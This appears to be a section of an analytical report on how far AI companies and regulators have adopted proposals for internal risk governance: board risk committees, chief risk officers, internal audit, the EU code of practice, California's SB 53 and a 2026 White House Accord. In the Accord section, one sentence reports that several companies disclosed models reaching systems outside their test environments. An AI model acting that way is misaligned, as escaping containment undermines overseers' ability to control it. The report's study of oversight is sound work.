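The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the paper in May 2025. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025), Pacchiardi and Reinstein report that both evaluators rated it highly, and they disclose a minor conflict of interest in one evaluation. Both evaluators had doubts about what the results show.

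The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns that the survey sample may over-represent safety-minded people. Schuett and colleagues concede that their selection of experts and people's decisions about whether to respond could both have skewed the results. They are less worried about the sample's size, because the 92 people they invited included many of the leading experts in a small field. That is a fair point about how well the sample represents the field, but it does not address the evaluator's concern, since people who specialize in AI safety are likely to favor safety practices already.

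The other evaluator noticed that some of the statements came from practices the labs already had or planned, so lab staff were partly approving of their own employers' policies. This could have inflated support for risk assessments and red teaming. It is less of a problem for the committee, the CRO and internal audit, which labs did not appear to have. For these structures, I think a bigger problem is that respondents never had to choose between alternatives, such as a risk committee and a full board with more technical expertise. They rated each statement separately and could agree with everything, as many nearly did. Only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement.

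The survey's wording also made agreement easier. Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, quote an evaluator who asks whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits "if they significantly delayed product releases". The same question applies to a board committee. Two respondents could both have ticked "strongly agree" while one imagined a committee that can block a release and the other a committee that hears a quarterly presentation. They might also have had different dates in mind, because the statements did not specify whether labs should act immediately or only as they approached AGI.

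Schuett and colleagues anticipated this objection. They suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because it identifies ideas with broad support that others can then work out in detail. This is a good defense of the survey as a first step, since it helps someone deciding whether to design a board risk committee to know that few experts reject the idea outright. But that person can learn almost nothing from the survey about which design the experts would accept, or about why they agreed, since Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons.

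The paper nevertheless concludes that labs "need to improve their risk management practices" and should seriously consider all four structures: internal audit, a CRO, a board risk committee and a tailored form of ERM. An evaluator found it difficult to see how this conclusion follows from the results. The criticism is reasonable, because respondents said only what labs should do, and the evidence of a gap comes from the authors' separate reading of public information. Together, these suggest that labs without the structures were not doing what most respondents wanted. Even that claim is weak for ERM, because only 57% agreed.

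### A later survey

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked a broader group whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful discrimination. Of the 303 people they approached, 76 completed the survey. The respondents included specialists in critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination and weapons of mass destruction as well as AI safety. Only 7.9% worked in industry.

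The surveys are not fully independent. Noemi Dreksler co-authored both, Schuett commented on a draft of the later paper, and at least three people answered both.

Uuk and colleagues combined board risk committees, CROs and internal audit with ethics boards and a rule that more than one person must authorize important decisions. Between 59% and 79% of respondents, depending on the risk, agreed that this package would be effective, compared with 62% to 87% for third-party audits of models before deployment. Uuk and colleagues still recommend the package as one of eight priority measures, partly because more than 40% of respondents included it among the ten measures they thought would work best together.

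This is better evidence than the 2023 survey on whether experts expect the structures to work, but it has two large drawbacks. Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it, which are the conditions most in doubt. The bundling also hides which parts of the package they liked.

In a small pilot in June 2024, Uuk and colleagues had 15 attendees of an AI safety conference rate 37 measures, with the three structures listed separately. The paper's list seems to run from the highest-rated measure to the lowest, since it begins with the five best-scoring measures and ends with the five worst-scoring. If so, internal audit came 28th, the CRO 31st and the board risk committee 32nd. Fifteen people are too few to settle anything, but the result fits the 2023 survey, in which hardly anyone objected to these structures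 but experts rated many other measures more highly.

Unlike the 2023 survey, the main survey invited respondents to explain their ratings. Many saw the package as helpful, and several called it a necessary foundation that might not be enough without outside oversight or a strong safety culture. They expected it to do more about concrete dangers, such as cyberattacks, than about gradual harm to democracy. Some worried about bureaucracy or a false sense of security. One respondent had seen similar structures in finance, where firms often gamed them or they did not work. Another recommended the three lines of defense.

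## Which of the proposals have companies and regulators adopted?

Companies and regulators have adopted some of the proposals in part. OpenAI's board has a safety committee, the European Union's code of practice divides responsibility for risk much as the three lines of defense model does, and six companies told the White House in September 2026 that auditors would check their safeguards. AI companies' publications contain much less evidence of internal audit or a central risk team.

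The starting point was low, since in 2024 Schuett had seen no public sign of the structures he proposed.

### What companies had promised by December 2025

The most detailed later check is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI. It scores the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, with higher percentages for fuller commitments. The table shows how four leading developers scored on the criteria closest to Schuett's proposals, and the highest score among all 12 companies on each.

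| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Highest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 90% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Central risk function | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
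| All risk governance criteria | 49% | 35% | 12% | 15% | 49% |

According to a heading in the assessment, three companies have a board-level risk committee, but the text beneath it says that Anthropic has no designated committee, which leaves OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company.

No company had a central team that coordinated all its AI risk management. Nvidia scored highest because it mentioned "teams tasked with risk management", though it did not specify their roles. OpenAI scored zero. In 2024, Schuett had left open whether the company's new Safety Advisory Group would become such a team. The group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and remaining risks and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. SaferAI gave the group 90% as an advisory committee, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it.

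Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest equivalent to a chief risk officer (CRO) at any of the 12 companies. The officer approves decisions to train or deploy models and makes sure the safety framework has enough resources. SaferAI could not tell whether this was a first-line or a second-line job. Schuett's CRO supports and challenges the managers who make release decisions, but Anthropic's officer approves them. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Schuett's organization chart puts a chief scientific officer in the first line. The officer also receives anonymous reports from staff who think the company has broken its own policy, whereas Schuett wanted whistleblowers to have a contact outside management. Only complaints about the officer go to directors.

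SaferAI scored companies' published documents, so its percentages may overstate or understate what the companies do in practice. The scores also depend partly on the graders' judgment. The gap between documents and practice is probably widest at the large technology companies, which usually have risk staff and internal auditors already. Meta, for example, scored zero for internal audit because its safety framework gives internal auditors no role. That is a real weakness in the framework, but Meta may still have internal auditors.

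Companies could make much better governance commitments by copying their peers. One that matched the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. This gap was wider than for any other part of risk management. SaferAI suggests that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas risk analysis for frontier AI still needs new methods. That supports Schuett's view that AI companies should borrow what already exists. Some of the best commitments came from companies that do not build the most capable models. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, promised a management risk committee and annual external audits. Such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

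The assessment is also the clearest case of Schuett's work influencing others, specifically people who judge AI companies. Its criteria adapt a risk management framework that Siméon Campos and colleagues published earlier in 2025. According to the assessment, many of the criteria include practices with broad support in the 2023 survey. Campos also co-wrote the assessment, so SaferAI was grading companies against its own idea of good risk management. It is much harder to establish whether Schuett's work has influenced the companies themselves.

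### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors, like the board risk committee Schuett proposed. According to the framework that SaferAI assessed, the committee can review management's decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In September 2024, OpenAI said that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. A year later, when OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments that the committee would stay with the non-profit parent and could halt a release.

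The committee therefore has a narrower remit than a board risk committee but more power. A typical risk committee oversees how a company manages all its risks, including financial and legal ones, and leaves individual products to management. OpenAI's committee deals with the safety and security of AI models and can stop a model. This fills a gap in Schuett's paper, which did not say what powers the committee should have. The information problem remains, because OpenAI's framework mentions no internal auditors, which leaves the directors dependent on management's reports and whatever outside checks the company arranges.

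Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from the board and can elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic consults the trust on changes to the safety framework and sends it reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before deployment. The board receives the same kinds of report.

A trust of this kind can influence who sits on the board and so how much directors care about safety. A risk committee gives some of those directors the job of overseeing risk. Anthropic's trust does not make a committee redundant, because replacing directors is a slow and drastic response to a flawed test. The trustees would also first have to learn of the flaw from reports that pass through the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

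### What a stock market listing requires

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are both listed on Nasdaq. US securities rules require companies like these to have an audit committee of independent directors, but not a board risk committee. Nasdaq does not require an internal audit function. It proposed requiring one in 2013 but withdrew the proposal after companies objected. The New York Stock Exchange does require one, to assess the company's risk management and internal controls. An AI company's choice of exchange could therefore determine whether it must have internal auditors.

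Even then, those auditors would not have to examine dangerous capabilities. Listing rules exist to protect investors, and an audit plan that concentrates on revenue, tax and data protection would satisfy them. Board committees don't have to cover dangerous capabilities either. Meta's board has an audit and risk oversight committee. In 2025, Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust problems. On paper, this is close to what Schuett proposed, but it came from a dispute about competition law and does little to clarify who oversees the risks of Google DeepMind's models.

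### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm). These companies can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Commitment 8 of the Code's safety and security chapter is the closest that any regulator has come to Schuett's scheme. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

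- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- **Support and monitoring** belong to at least one other executive, such as a CRO, who must not also be responsible for research or product development.
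- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a chief audit executive, with the support of an internal audit function or its equivalent, and of outsiders where appropriate.

The last three match the three lines, though the Code doesn't use that name. The ban on one person holding the roles in both the second and third bullet points is especially useful, because it prevents a risk officer from also being in charge of the research. The Code also asks companies to give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Critics of the three lines in banking had complained about risk-taking incentives.

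These arrangements are not strictly compulsory. A company that adopts them, as appropriate to the risks of its models, can presume that it has allocated responsibility properly, but it may try to show this in another way. Phrases such as "or equivalent" give companies further flexibility. OpenAI's safety committee seems to fit the description of an oversight body. Anthropic might argue that its trust does too, though the trust mainly elects directors and so does not fit the description well. The Code covers only systemic risks, so it does not require the company-wide risk management that Schuett favored.

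GovAI is linked to the Code through Markus Anderljung, who wrote the 2023 survey with six others and was a vice-chair of the working group on internal risk management and governance that helped to draft the Code. This makes some influence likely, but it does not show that Commitment 8 came from Schuett's papers, since anyone who borrowed from banking regulation could have arrived at the same four parts.

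### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is much less specific. Large developers must publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only inside the company. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it, but the law does not say what those practices should be. A company could meet this requirement with three lines of defense and a board risk committee, or with a single responsible executive.

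SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who deal with catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers. Developers must generally pass these reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. This creates one of the channels to the board that Schuett wanted, but the law does not require the independent auditors who would investigate the reports.

A developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies' promises some legal force, but it may discourage companies from making them. For example, a developer that commits to annual internal audits risks a penalty if it skips one, but it would face little risk if it committed only to "appropriate" governance.

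### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. The two-page document describes four layers of protection, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. First, companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal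 and external auditors.

This arrangement closely resembles Schuett's design, especially in the last layer, where the board would hear from both the people who manage the risk and people who check their work. It would hear from both groups in one committee, which is less likely to miss a disagreement between them than the two committees Schuett proposes.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the internal team is independent of management and reports to the board, which would make it internal audit. If it reports to the chief executive instead, it is closer to a compliance department and much less useful to the board. The reference to "internal auditors" in the fourth layer suggests internal audit, but the White House's later description of a team to "monitor model safety" fits a compliance department at least as well.

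The four layers omit other parts of Schuett's scheme. They include no chief risk officer and no separate second line to support and challenge the people who build the models. They focus on models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, rather than on all of a company's risks. Unlike at a bank, no supervisor has the power to inspect the arrangements. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The Accord itself acknowledges that legislation may eventually make sense.

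The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists what they agreed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board is weaker, because companies "will aim to" have an independent committee review compliance by the same date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

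Schuett explains that an audit compares a company with criteria set in advance. It is therefore a little odd that the companies may hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. Each company also sets those standards for itself, so an auditor could find full compliance with weak rules. The board committee might hold its first review on the day the standards come into force, when there would be almost nothing to review. The companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish. The December commitments will show fairly soon whether companies are willing to create these structures, but it will take longer to learn whether the auditors and committees find anything.

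The Accord has no documented connection to Schuett's papers or the 2023 survey. Recent incidents are a more obvious cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments, which the Accord specifically asks companies to prevent. The Accord's vocabulary of internal controls, external auditors and independent board committees is also standard in financial reporting. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of listed companies. Schuett and the White House may both have borrowed from financial reporting.

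### GovAI's work on outside reviews

Meanwhile, GovAI's researchers have paid more attention to checks by outsiders. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood, Schuett and colleagues consider how an independent party could assess whether a company follows its own safety framework. They offer options, from minimal to comprehensive, for who does the review, what information the reviewer sees, how much to publish and what happens when the reviewer finds a problem.

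Internal auditors inform the board, but an outside review can also reassure regulators, customers and the public, who have no reason to take a company's word. The company must then show outsiders sensitive information and risk damage to its reputation.

Anthropic had already promised something similar. The framework that SaferAI assessed provides for a third-party review roughly once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company wrote a required report on a model's capabilities without checking whether the report's conclusions were right. Outsiders might not learn what the reviewer found, because none of the 12 companies committed to letting external evaluators report without interference.
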